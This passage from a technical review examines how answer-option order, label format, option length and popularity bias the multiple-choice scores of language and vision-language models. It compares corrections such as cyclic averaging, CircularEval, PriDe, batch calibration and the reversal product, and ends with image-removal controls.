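Label mass did not follow accuracy. Rounding the 1.7B model to 4 bits raised its label mass from 73.2% to 82.7% while its accuracy fell. Averaging also improved calibration, meaning the probabilities more closely matched how often the answers were right.

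The problem grows with the number of options. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) found this with text questions that asked Qwen3-8B to sort customers' requests to a bank, with between 2 and 20 options. With two options, shuffling them once changed 4.7% of choices made from a single order and 0.3% of choices based on an average over the cyclic orders. With 20 options, it changed 17.0% and 10.3%, respectively. Two options have only two orders, so the rotations cover them all. With more options, the rotations cover only some of the orders, and the starting order determines which ones enter the average.

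Their alternative, Runoff, first asks a yes-or-no question about each option separately and keeps the few that score highest, usually at least three. It then ranks these by score and averages the label log-probabilities over the rotations of that ranking. Neither step uses the original order of the options, so shuffling them cannot change the result if the model always answers the same prompt the same way. With 20 options, Runoff was about as accurate as cyclic averaging and three to four times faster.

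A tester could achieve order invariance just by listing the options alphabetically every time, but the model's label preference would then affect every answer in full. Runoff avoids this by putting each leading option in every position once.

To measure how much a cyclic set misses, Ok and colleagues ran eight text models on all 24 orders of four options. On average, 38% of questions flipped within the cyclic set and 47% within the full set. About one in ten of the questions that were stable in the cyclic orders flipped in another, equally balanced set of four orders. But on each benchmark, the models ranked almost identically by either flip rate. Cyclic orders are therefore good enough for comparing models, but they cannot show that a particular answer is stable in every order.

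### CircularEval

CircularEval uses the same rotations but gives a model credit for a question only if it answers correctly in every rotation. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for vision-language models, using written answers to questions with two to four options. In the paper's example, a model asked how many apples an image contains picks the right number in only three of the four rotations, so it gets no credit. The tester can stop at the first wrong answer, which saves passes.

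The rule is now common in tests with images. The Polish benchmark in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) uses it because it takes fewer runs than testing every order of the options. Scores under this rule are much lower than ordinary accuracy, and *OnceSelect* (2026) warns against comparing the two.

The chance level also falls steeply with the number of options. A model that guessed independently on each rotation would pass 25% of two-option questions, 0.4% of four-option questions and about one in 800,000 seven-option questions. *MangaUB* (2024), a benchmark of questions about manga with up to seven options, therefore adds a score for questions with more than four options. This score counts a question as correct if the model chooses the right answer more often than any other answer across the rotations.

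*Evaluating Visual and Cultural Interpretation* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2024) applied CircularEval to K-Viscuit, a benchmark it introduced with 657 questions about images of Korean culture. Accuracy fell by 16.9% to 30.4% relative to the ordinary score, with the largest drop for Molmo-7B-D. The paper suggests that the models rely on the positions of the options instead of robust reasoning. The drop alone does not prove this, because a model with no preferred position also loses credit if it switches between two answers when the options are reordered. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones show large drops too.

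Some of the accuracy lost under CircularEval can come from variation between runs rather than from option order. *Frame Evidence* (2026) tested a GPT model on 288 questions about spatial relations across several images. The model scored 45.5% in the original order and 18.8% under CircularEval. Repeating the original order gave nearly the same accuracy, 45.1%, but changed 46.5% of the answers. The three rotated orders changed between 41% and 49% of the answers, about as many as the repeat.

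Ok and colleagues found the same with text questions for two of three commercial models that replied with a single letter. For GPT-6 Luna, repeating the prompt changed 16.8% of answers and reordering changed 21.0%, so order had some effect of its own. With written answers, a same-order repeat like the one in Facet-Probe is needed to distinguish order effects from random variation.

### Pooling orders with images

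*VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on pooling with images. It crops the results of competing computer-vision methods from figures in research papers and places two to four of them side by side in one image, each under a letter. The model has to choose the best result on a named criterion, such as sharpness, and the correct answer is the one claimed to be best in the source paper. Because the options are part of the image, each new order requires a new image.

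On 309 such questions, averaging accuracy over the cyclic orders changed six models' scores by −1.6 to +3.7 points. The models' individual choices were much less stable than these averages. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same result in every order on 64.7% of questions, and the small model Gemma-4-E4B did so on only 20.4%, compared with 13.8% for random guessing.

Voting over the orders lowered the scores of five of the six models, by 8.7 points for Gemma-4-E4B. One reason is that the researchers counted ties as wrong. On a two-option question, the vote is tied whenever the model's answers under the two orders differ, so voting is as strict as CircularEval.

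Averaging log-probabilities worked much better. On a separate set of 538 questions, it raised Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy from 47.0% to 56.7%, using 2.8 calls per question. Those prompts contained more information, so the gain is not directly comparable with the loss from voting. The difference is still plausible, because averaging keeps information that voting discards about how close the options were in each order.

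Vu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on other questions, with each question's options in every cyclic order. In one set of runs, this raised its accuracy with a single call per question from 50.4% to 61.0%. Training on only one reordered copy of each question raised accuracy by 7.3 points.

### Flip rate and positional skew

We can measure two properties of a model without an answer key from its choices in a balanced set of orders, where each option's content takes every label equally often. The flip rate $F$ counts any change in the chosen content between orders as a flip, as in Facet-Probe. The positional skew measures how unevenly the model's answers fall across the labels.

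Ok and colleagues proved how the two are related. If a model always chooses the same content for a question, its answers land on every label equally often, each with a share of $1/K$. Only flipping questions can make the overall shares uneven. Let $f(\ell)$ be the share of all answers that fall on label $\ell$, and $g(\ell)$ the share among flipping questions only. Then

$$f(\ell) = (1-F)\frac{1}{K} + F\,g(\ell)$$

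Subtracting $1/K$ from both sides gives

$$f(\ell) - \frac{1}{K} = F\left(g(\ell) - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Every deviation from an even share is thus $F$ times the deviation among the flipping questions. The same holds for their standard deviations (SD):

$$\mathrm{SD}(f) = F \times \mathrm{SD}(g)$$

The term on the left is the spread of the label selection rates, and $\mathrm{SD}(g)$ is the positional skew.

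In the heron example, the model's answers are "A", "C", "B" and "A", so the shares of A, B, C and D are 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and their standard deviation is 0.177. If 40% of a benchmark's questions behave like this and the rest are stable, the overall shares are 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. Their standard deviation is 0.071, which is 0.4 times 0.177.

The same spread can therefore come from many flips with a mild preference or a few flips with a strong one. The identity also holds when all *K*! orders are used, but not generally for random subsets of them. With four random orders, the two sides of the identity typically differed by about a sixth, but the tester can calculate a correction without knowing the right answers.

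Ok and colleagues then measured both factors with label readouts from 41 text-only models on 12 benchmarks. The flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Flips were also more common on questions where the model was less certain. In about 85% of pairs of one flipping and one stable question, the flipping question had the smaller gap between its two highest label probabilities. These results support the near-tie explanation, but only for text models.

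The positional skew correlated much more weakly with accuracy (−0.33). It mainly followed the label preferences that the researchers estimated from a separate 5% of the questions, and answers that flipped tended to move to the preferred labels. However, shuffling the contents cannot separate token bias from position bias.

A model with a low flip rate can still answer badly, since it can choose the same wrong content every time. Ok and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy alongside both factors. They also compare ways of reducing these factors, some of which mostly affect one of them.

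### Options that cannot move freely

Some options lose their meaning when the order changes. *LegalBench.PT* found 18 questions with options such as "Both options a) and b) are possible" or "None of the above". If a question referred to particular letters, the paper left its options in their original order. If the last option was "none" or "all" of the above, the paper kept it last and shuffled the others.

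If one option always stays last, rotating the others doesn't cancel the effect of its label. With the preferences from the heron example, "none of the above" would receive −0.8 in every order, while the other three options would average about +0.27 over their rotations. The comparison among those three would be fair, but "none of the above" would be at a disadvantage of about 1.07.

*A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (2024) replaced every correct option with "None of the above" and put it in random positions across five versions of a text-only exam. The random placement spreads the label preferences, but "above" makes little sense when the option comes first. "None of the other options" would avoid the problem.

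Ordered scales such as "never, rarely, often, always" become unnatural when rotated, for example to "often, always, never, rarely". Testers can instead present the scale forwards and backwards, which keeps neighbouring answers together. This cancels a steady preference for the start or end of the list but does not cancel a preference for the extremes or the middle. When the labels are the ratings, as in Licht's scales from 1 to 9, shuffling cannot separate a preference for "7" as a symbol from a judgement that the rating should be 7.

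## Correcting the scores for label preferences

Cyclic averaging needs one pass per option for every question. To reduce compute, some methods estimate a model's label preferences once and remove them from the scores for every question, while others use only two option orders per question. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from text-only models.

### PriDe

PriDe, which Zheng and colleagues developed for text models, is a form of prior correction. It estimates how much a model favours each label and divides the label probabilities by that estimate:

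1. Draw a small random sample of the questions, for example 5%, and run each one in all its cyclic orders.
2. For each sampled question, average the log-probability of each label over the orders.
3. Apply a softmax to these averages, so that they become probabilities that add up to 1. Average the results over the sampled questions to get the prior.
4. Run each remaining question once, divide each label's probability by its prior and choose the label with the highest result.

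The sampled questions don't need step 4, because the tester can average their probabilities over the orders directly.

Step 2 works because each label carries every content once. Averaging by content, as in cyclic averaging, cancels the label preferences. Averaging by label cancels the support for the contents instead:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K} \log q_r(\ell) = b_\ell + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c} s_c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K} \log Z_r$$

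Here $q_r(\ell)$ is the renormalised probability of label $\ell$ in order $r$, and the other symbols mean the same as in the formula for cyclic averaging. The last two terms are the same for every label, so only the preferences affect the prior.

The table applies this to the heron question, where the model's preferences were +0.6, +0.2, 0 and −0.8. It then uses the resulting prior to correct a second question, which the model has answered in one order only:

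| Label | Heron question, mean score | Prior | Second question, probability | After division, renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The choice on the second question changes from A to B. For 1,000 four-option questions, a 5% sample requires 1,150 passes in total, compared with 4,000 for full cyclic averaging.

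PriDe assumes that neither a model's support for an option's content nor its preference for a label depends on the order of the options. Using one prior for the whole test also assumes that label preferences are similar across questions. Zheng and colleagues found that the prior was stable whether they sampled 2% or 20% of the questions. A prior from one subject area also reduced bias in others, although accuracy could fall slightly when the areas were very different, as when they applied a prior from humanities questions to ARC. They recommend re-estimating the prior when the material changes.

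PriDe mostly changed answers the model had been unsure about, and the new choice was usually among the model's original top two. This fits the near-tie explanation of selection bias. To check that the prior reflects real preferences, Ok and colleagues also divided by a scrambled prior, with the same numbers assigned to the wrong labels. The correct prior reduced positional skew by about 36% and raised accuracy by 0.5 points, while the scrambled one increased skew by about 34% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

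### Batch calibration

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, estimate the preferences without reordering anything. They average each label's log-score over a batch of $M$ questions and subtract the average:

$$\text{score}(\ell \mid x_i) = \log p(\ell \mid x_i) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(\ell \mid x_m)$$

If label A has an average log-probability of −1.0 and label B has an average of −1.8, the correction raises B's score by 0.8 relative to A's on every question. The method needs no extra passes, because the averages come from questions the tester has to run anyway. About ten questions were enough in the paper's tests.

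Those tests used text classification with named classes instead of lettered options. Over 13 tasks, batch calibration raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4% and the larger PaLM 2-L's from 75.2% to 81.1%. But on the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, PaLM 2-L's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 79.6%. The paper also reports an average gain of 12% on three image-classification tasks, but those tests used CLIP, which matches pictures to class descriptions and does not generate text.

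An older method replaces the question with a supposedly neutral text such as "N/A" and treats the resulting probabilities as the prior. But "N/A" is not always neutral. If the task is to judge whether one text follows from another and both are "N/A", the model may label them a match. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, this correction lowered PaLM 2-S's score from 81.2% to 56.9%, while batch calibration raised it to 82.5%. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) also uses a prompt without content, running it many times to find which positions a model picks most often. It then places answers according to the inverse of that bias, so that a model gains less from guessing the position it usually picks.

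Batch calibration treats any uneven use of the labels as bias, even when the answer key itself is uneven. If B is the right answer to 40% of the questions, a good model should choose B more often, but the correction lowers its scores for B. Shuffling each question's options evens out the answer key over a large test, but not reliably over ten questions. With four options, each label is correct for 2.5 of the ten questions on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. PriDe avoids this problem because each option's content appears under every label.

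### Corrections for vision-language models

Atabuzzaman and colleagues developed a correction for vision-language models along with their benchmark of birds, dogs, aircraft and other subjects. It combines a general and a contextual estimate of label bias. For the general estimate, they give the model several question templates without meaningful content, with the options in random order, and average the probability of each label. For the contextual estimate, they average the label probabilities over a random 10% of the real questions. They subtract the mean of each estimate from its four values, then average the two estimates to get a bias value $B_\ell$ for each label.

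The correction then changes each label's logit by an amount that depends on the model's confidence:

$$z'_\ell = z_\ell - \frac{\alpha}{1 + e^{\,m - \tau}}\, B_\ell$$

The confidence $m$ is the highest of the four logits minus their mean. By default, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\tau$ is 2, so the multiplier is 0.5 at a confidence of 2 and about 0.05 at a confidence of 5. The method therefore changes confident answers very little.

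Even for uncertain answers, the default correction is much weaker than dividing by a prior. Suppose both estimates give A an average probability of 0.55 and the other labels 0.15 each. At a confidence of 2, the default correction lowers A's score by 0.20 relative to the others, whereas dividing by those probabilities would lower it by 1.30.

The accuracies below, in per cent, are for the normal label order. "Named" means that the options included the name of the breed, species or model:

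| Questions | LLaVA-1.5-13B, before | After | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, medium, named | 45.0 | 66.3 | – | – |
| Aircraft, medium, unnamed | 38.6 | 48.9 | 84.6 | 84.0 |
| Dogs, hard, named | 29.2 | 34.5 | 76.8 | 78.7 |
| Food, hard, unnamed | 48.9 | 51.9 | 87.3 | 89.1 |
| Birds, hard, named | 28.3 | 30.0 | 76.7 | 76.0 |
| Aircraft, hard, named | 21.7 | 21.7 | 71.1 | 71.7 |

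LLaVA gained up to 21.3 points, while Qwen's results changed by −0.7 to +1.8 points. On the hard aircraft questions, LLaVA scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and the correction did not help. Removing a label preference can reveal the right answer only if the model already gives that answer some support. The default correction can shift one label's score relative to another's by at most 0.9, so if the researchers used it for the dog questions, many of LLaVA's answers must have been near-ties.

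The researchers also had a language model rewrite some questions in a more natural style, and LLaVA still gained 1.2 to 5.0 points. These results are all accuracies, so they do not measure how often reordering the options would still change the corrected answers.

*Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026) drops the assumption that one prior suits every question. In its task, a model has to pick the right image from several. The method uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how much it draws on each part of the input, to estimate the probability $\pi_k(x)$ that image $k$ is the right one. It then mixes bias patterns measured in advance for each position of the right image:

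$$P_{\text{prior}}(j \mid x) = \sum_{k} \pi_k(x)\, \hat{P}_{\text{bias}}(j \mid k)$$

If the attention clearly favours one image, the prior is close to the pattern for that image's position; otherwise, it is close to an average of all the patterns. The tester needs the model's attention weights, which commercial interfaces do not normally provide.

### The reversal product

In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) run each question with its options in one order and then in reverse. They multiply the two probabilities each option's text receives, which is equivalent to adding the log-probabilities, and choose the option with the largest product. In the heron example, the order "egret, stork, crane, heron" gives egret a score of 1.3 and heron 0.2, so the model is wrong. In the reverse order, egret scores −0.1 and heron 1.6. The sums are 1.2 for egret and 1.8 for heron,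 so the method correctly chooses heron.

With the text model GPT-3.5, the method raised accuracy on six tests by 2.3 to 4.6 points over the average of the two single orders. Reversing only the labels, or reversing the lines while each answer kept its label, gave similar gains on MMLU of 2.2 and 2.6 points.

They also tested two alternatives. The first divides each label's probability by how often the model chose that label on about 200 other questions. It raised accuracy by 9.6 points on MathQA but only 0.1 on ARC-Challenge. On MathQA, accuracy rose from 12.8% to 22.4%, which is only slightly above the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

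The second method is for models whose probabilities the tester can't see. If the first answer is the label the model prefers, the tester instead uses the answer it gives with the order reversed. With ordinary reversal, this lowered accuracy by up to 5.8 points on Winogrande, a two-option test, and all six models did worse. The rule cannot help a model that answers "A" both times, because it replaces one biased choice with another.

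Like averaging the two log-scores, the product cannot cancel a preference for outer labels over inner ones, so it only partly removes a preference for a single label. For example, if a model prefers A alone, with +3 for A and −1 for each other label, averaging leaves +1 for A and D and −1 for B and C, which is a preference for the outer labels.

Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial preferences to text models' label scores on MMLU. Neither a steady preference for early labels nor an alternating preference for A and C over B and D changed any of the reversal product's answers, but the product left a preference for outer over inner labels almost entirely uncorrected. PriDe largely removed all three preferences once the researchers re-estimated its prior.

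### Position-invariant accuracy

Position-invariant accuracy makes the scoring stricter and leaves the probabilities unchanged. As in CircularEval, a question counts as correct only if the model gets it right in every order tested. The name of the score and the set of orders vary between studies. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) requires the right answer in both the original order and a shuffled one. *Revisiting the Self-Consistency Challenges in Multi-Choice Question Formats* (2024) recommends "consistent accuracy" over equivalent versions of a question, which include shuffled options, different labels and a true-or-false format.

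A biased model's score depends on which orders are used. On four-option questions, a model that always answers "A" scores about 6% if the second order is a random shuffle, the same as a model that guesses independently each time. If the second order is the reverse of the first, it scores zero, because the correct option cannot be at A both times. The score can be computed from written answers alone, but it does not recover correct answers hidden by the model's label preferences.

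### How the methods compare

In October 2026, Ok and colleagues compared the main corrections using label probabilities from 41 text models. They estimated each prior from 5% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Their version of batch calibration averages label probabilities over the cyclic orders of each sampled question's answer options, which removes the problem with uneven answer keys.

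The placement range in the table is the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy when all the correct answers are moved to one label. Stable wrong answers are questions on which the model chooses the same wrong content in every cyclic order. The results are averages over benchmarks with at least three options:

| Method | Questions that stop flipping | Questions that start flipping | Change in skew | Placement range, points | Change in accuracy, points | Change in stable wrong answers, points |
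|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | – | 16.7 | – | – |
| PriDe | 3.5% | 2.7% | −32% | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch calibration | 2.6% | 1.3% | −39% | 8.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | 15.9% | 0.9% | −24% | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal | 16.7% | 1.0% | −37% | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| Batch calibration, then reversal | 16.9% | 0.9% | −46% | 4.6 | +2.9 | +6.8 |

PriDe and the reversal product narrow the placement range by similar amounts, but in different ways. PriDe leaves the flip rate almost unchanged and spreads the changing answers more evenly across the labels. Among questions whose answers flipped before the correction, the share of answers on the model's preferred label fell from 34.9% to 22.8%.

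If the model had the same fixed label preferences on every question, PriDe would have removed nearly all the flips. The preferences may differ between questions or depend on the order of the options, or the estimates may be inaccurate. The study does not separate these causes.

The reversal product combines evidence from two orders, so many answers no longer change with the order. It also makes model rankings more reliable. Without correction, 15.4% of model pairs swapped places on a benchmark when the order changed. PriDe did not change that figure, while the reversal product reduced it to 10.6%.

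Applying PriDe before the reversal product helps because PriDe reduces the preference for outer or inner labels, which reversal cannot cancel, and reversal stabilizes many of the answers that PriDe leaves unstable. Adding PriDe did not reduce the ranking swaps any further. Applying PriDe before batch calibration improved little on batch calibration alone, since both methods mainly reduce skew.

Whether a method appears to reduce bias can also depend on how bias is measured. As Ok and colleagues note, *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) found that PriDe reduced the spread of recall across labels but, on average, worsened two other measures of bias.

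### Stable answers can be wrong

The reversal product improves stability more than accuracy because a correction can make an answer consistent across orders without making it right. Suppose a model is right in two of the four orders on each of two questions, so its accuracy is 50%. If a correction makes the model choose the right content in every order on one question and the same wrong content in every order on the other, both answers are stable but accuracy is still 50%.

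In the October comparison, the reversal product settled on a wrong answer for about 39% of the questions it stopped from flipping. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that answer's content more often than any other across the cyclic orders and their reverses. In 38% of them, it had switched only between wrong options across the cyclic orders.

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, give a more extreme example from text questions. In one of their methods, the model writes an answer without seeing the options, and a program then picks the option with the most similar wording. Reordering the options cannot change the result, so the flip rate was zero, but accuracy fell sharply.

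They also had models score each option separately from 0 to 100. This removes the effect of order too, but the models often gave several options the same score. On 21.2% of MMLU questions, a tie-breaking rule decided whether Llama 3.1 8B was marked right. The method also did 12 to 23 points worse than ordinary multiple choice on questions with options such as "all of the above", which make no sense alone.

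When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering, its accuracy on MMLU rose by 6.5 points and the spread of recall across labels fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points, but its flip rate barely changed, from 54.7% to 53.3%. A tester who looked only at recall would have wrongly concluded that the order of the options no longer mattered.

### What each method needs

| Method | Passes per four-option question | Label probabilities | Other requirements |
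|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe, 5% sample | 1.15 | Yes | Similar preferences across questions |
| Batch calibration | 1 | Yes | Correct answers spread evenly over the labels |
| 2025 correction for images | 1, plus the empty prompts | Yes | A 10% sample of real questions |
| Reversal product | 2 | Yes | None |
| Position-invariant accuracy | 2 or more | No | An answer key |

The first three methods estimate one value for each label, so they need a fixed number of options. A prior for A to D doesn't include a value for E, and preferences may change when the list gets longer. If a benchmark mixes questions with different numbers of options, the tester should estimate a separate prior for each number. The reversal product works with any number of options, and with two it covers every possible order.

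If an interface hides the probabilities, the tester can estimate them by sampling. Zheng and colleagues drew 100 answers per prompt to apply PriDe to GPT-3.5, which cancels most of PriDe's savings. For models with downloadable weights, *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* reduces the computation needed for extra option orders by storing the results of processing the question and reusing them. This should save even more with images if the picture comes before the options, because the model then processes its many visual tokens only once.

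Developers can also train a model to depend less on the order of the options. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* does this for text models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Ok and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Jinquan Zheng, Jia Yuan and others that rewards a text model for giving the answer it chooses most often across different orders, even if that answer is wrong. With images, Vu and colleagues obtained their gain of more than ten points by training on every cyclic order with known correct answers, which avoids rewarding wrong ones. Training requires access to the weights and more computation than the other corrections. It also changes the model, so the new score doesn't describe the model the tester set out to evaluate.

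## Influences that shuffling does not remove

Averaging over the cyclic orders cancels a fixed preference for a label, but not a preference that belongs to the content, such as a preference for long descriptions, because that preference moves with the content. Suppose that one part of the support for content $c$ comes from the picture, $v_c$, and another part comes from the text alone, $t_c$. With $b$ as the label preference, the score in order $r$ is

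$$v_c + t_c + b_{\ell_r(c)}$$

Averaging over the orders removes only the differences in the last term. In the heron example, heron had a support of 1.0 and egret 0.7. If a longer description added 0.5 to egret's support, egret would have the higher average, 1.2 to heron's 1.0. Features of the whole prompt, such as the punctuation around the labels, also stay the same when the options move.

### Prompt format

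Rosenthal and colleagues measured how much format affects the accuracy of seven vision-language models on five datasets. They combined four sets of labels (capital letters, lowercase letters, numbers and Roman numerals), four delimiters and three separators into 48 formats, and ran every question in all its rotations in each format. The table gives the ranges by which accuracy differed from a model's average on the same dataset. Each figure behind these ranges is an average over the 12 or 16 formats that share a label set, delimiter or separator, so single formats could deviate further.

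| Vision-language model | Change in accuracy, points | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −59 to +20 | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | −48 to +28 | 0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | −18 to +11 | below 75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | −3 to +3 | 100% |
| Gemma-3 | −1 to +1 | 100% |

The format could also change the ranking. On A-OKVQA, LLaVA-OneVision came second to last with lowercase letters in double brackets and first with capitals and full stops, a difference of nearly 50 points in accuracy. But Qwen2.5-VL came first in every format on MMBench and V\*Bench. Across all models and datasets, numbers lowered accuracy by about 10 points compared with lowercase letters, capitals raised it by about 6, and the separator had little effect.

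Much of this effect comes from the strict scoring of written answers, which gave no credit to a model that recognised the object but wrote its name instead of the label. A label readout would have hidden such failures unless the tester also checked the label mass. Accuracy still varied among cases with coverage above 75%, but at 75% coverage, badly formed answers could still lower accuracy by up to 25 points. The two models with full coverage give a cleaner estimate, and for them the format changed accuracy by at most 3 points.

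None of the corrections the researchers tried solved the problem. They ranked the seven models by average accuracy over all 48 formats, treated that ranking as correct, and counted how many models each method put in the same position. On A-OKVQA, the dataset's standard format placed three models correctly, PriDe placed two, and length-normalised option-text scores placed none. On HRBench-4K, the standard format placed one model correctly and the other two methods placed three each.

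This is a strict test because two models with almost equal accuracy can easily swap ranks. PriDe was also at a disadvantage because its prior came from V\*Bench, and label preferences can change with the material. They can also change with the format, as they did for LLaVA-1.5, which did not favour the same position in every format. Option-text scores don't depend on the format, but they measure a different ability, so they may not reproduce the target ranking.

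### Option length

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* tests whether vision-language models prefer long options. Its questions, mostly hard ones, come from the benchmark by Atabuzzaman and colleagues and cover birds, dogs, aircraft, cars and food. GPT-4o rewrote the options of each question in four ways: all long, all short, only the correct one short, and only the correct one long. The short options were about half the length of the long ones and named two or three visible features. The correct answer kept the same label in all four versions, so a label preference cannot explain differences in results between them.

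Compared with the version in which all options were long, accuracy fell by 2 to 38 points when only the correct option was short, apart from two cases in which it rose slightly. It rose by 1 to 70 points when only the correct option was long. These are the accuracies on the bird questions without species names, in per cent:

| Vision-language model | All long | All short | Only correct short | Only correct long |
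|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 26.7 | 31.2 | 8.9 | 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.9 | 61.0 | 26.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 68.0 | 61.3 | 37.2 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 72.3 | 63.2 | 47.3 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 62.8 | 45.2 | 92.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 80.0 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B could barely tell the birds apart when the options were equally long, yet it scored 96.8% when the correct option was the longest. Species names in the options reduced the effect, shrinking the gap between the last two columns from 66.8 to 43.2 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On food, which the models recognised more easily, the gap was only 13.5 points even without names.

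The gains from a longer correct option overstate the bias toward length, because the added text also gives the model more true features to match with the picture. The losses from longer wrong options are better evidence, because the models chose these options more often even though they contain more details that the picture can contradict, which should make them easier to reject.

The researchers also looked at where in the network the preference appears. A language model processes its input in a series of layers and normally computes token probabilities only after the last one. They applied this final step after every layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, computing probabilities over the labels alone, on 200 bird questions with a short correct option. All options started near a probability of 0.25. On the 144 questions the model got wrong, the correct label fell to 0.10 in the late layers, while the long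 wrong options averaged 0.31 each. On the 56 it got right, the correct label rose to 0.73.

The averages only weakly support the conclusion that late layers override visual evidence that the early layers contain. Equal probabilities in the early layers show no preference for the right answer, and sorting the questions by the model's final choice itself makes the two groups diverge by the last layer.

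Blurring the pictures gives more direct evidence that the length preference comes from the text. When the bird pictures were blurred, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 35.7% on questions with all-long options, and the accuracy gap between questions with a long correct option and those with a short one grew from 66.8 to 72.0 points. On the questions where the model wrongly chose a long option, the long options typically overtook the correct one at layer 11 instead of layer 19. This fits the additive model, in which the same $t_c$ decides more answers when $v_c$ shrinks.

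Two remedies reduced the bias but created other problems. Adding GPT-4o's description of the picture narrowed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gap on the bird questions to 22.3 points, but required a second model. Asking about each option separately and choosing the one with the highest probability of "Yes" reversed the bias, with the model scoring 62.8% when the correct option was short and 45.7% when it was long.

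### Popular options

A well-known name may attract a model in the same way as a long description, though the evidence so far comes from text-only questions. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. They kept each question and its correct answer fixed, varied the popularity of the wrong options, and placed the options in random positions. They tested 22 open models with the label readout and several commercial and reasoning models by their final answers. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, accuracy in per cent was:

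| Text-only test | Random wrong options | All wrong options more popular | One very popular, two moderately | All less popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 34.8 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 26.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 58.7 | – | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | – | 64.6 |

Abdallah and colleagues emphasise a correlation of about −0.9 between an answer's correctness and its popularity when all the wrong options are more popular than the correct one. Most of that correlation follows from the design, since any wrong choice is then more popular than the correct answer. The effect on accuracy looks smaller. The commercial models lost 6 to 7 points, while the open models in the table lost nothing with three popular wrong options but 3 to 6 points with a single very popular one. Abdallah and colleagues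 suggest that some famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question.

One correction divides each option's probability by an estimated popularity prior and raises accuracy by up to 54.1 points under strong popularity pressure. However, when the correct option is always the least popular, a rule that picks the least popular name would score 100%. A correction that lowers the scores of popular names can therefore achieve high accuracy in that setting even if the model does not know the answers.

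### Removing or changing the image

The largest influence from the text may be the question itself. A model that knows that bananas are usually yellow can answer a question about a banana's colour without looking. According to *Mirage Probes* (2026), the output alone does not show whether a model relied on the text when it had an image. Testers therefore compare its answers with those it gives under altered inputs:

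| Control | What the model receives | What the control isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | The question and options, without an image | What the wording, general knowledge and memorised answers can achieve |
| Blank image | A uniform image of the usual size | The effect of having visual tokens that carry no useful detail |
| Blurred image | Coarse shapes and colours | Dependence on fine detail |
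| Swapped image | The image from another question | Dependence on this particular image |
| No question | The image and the options | Clues that make the question unnecessary |

*Jako Tako or Fluent?* uses the first and last of these controls on its Polish benchmark.

Controls that remove or replace the image can mislead. Without an image, a model may be about to write that it cannot see one. Scoring the labels still produces a choice, so question-only accuracy can be higher than it is for written answers. A black image can count as evidence that an object is absent. A swapped image may show one of the wrong options, which pushes accuracy below the question-only level.

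An answer can also stay the same by chance when there are few options. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore degrades the image in steps and counts an answer as independent of the image only if it stays the same at every step. Partly damaging an image is a much weaker test than removing it. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a LLaVA model scored 94% on 300 questions with intact images, 88% with about half of each image blacked out and 78% with about three quarters blacked out. Without images, it always gave the negative answer, which was right for half the questions.

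### The share of a score that depends on the image

The simplest estimate compares accuracy with the right image to accuracy under one of the controls:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{image}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{image}}}$$

Wang (2026), in *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility*, provides the numbers for a worked example. Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote answers to 2,000 four-option questions about medical figures, with the right image, with no image and with a swapped one:

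| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with the right image | 51.70% |
| Accuracy with no image | 36.45% |
| Accuracy with a swapped image | 31.25% |
| Right with the right image, wrong with the swapped one | 29.05% |
| Wrong with the right image, right with the swapped one | 8.60% |
| Right only with the right image | 17.55% |
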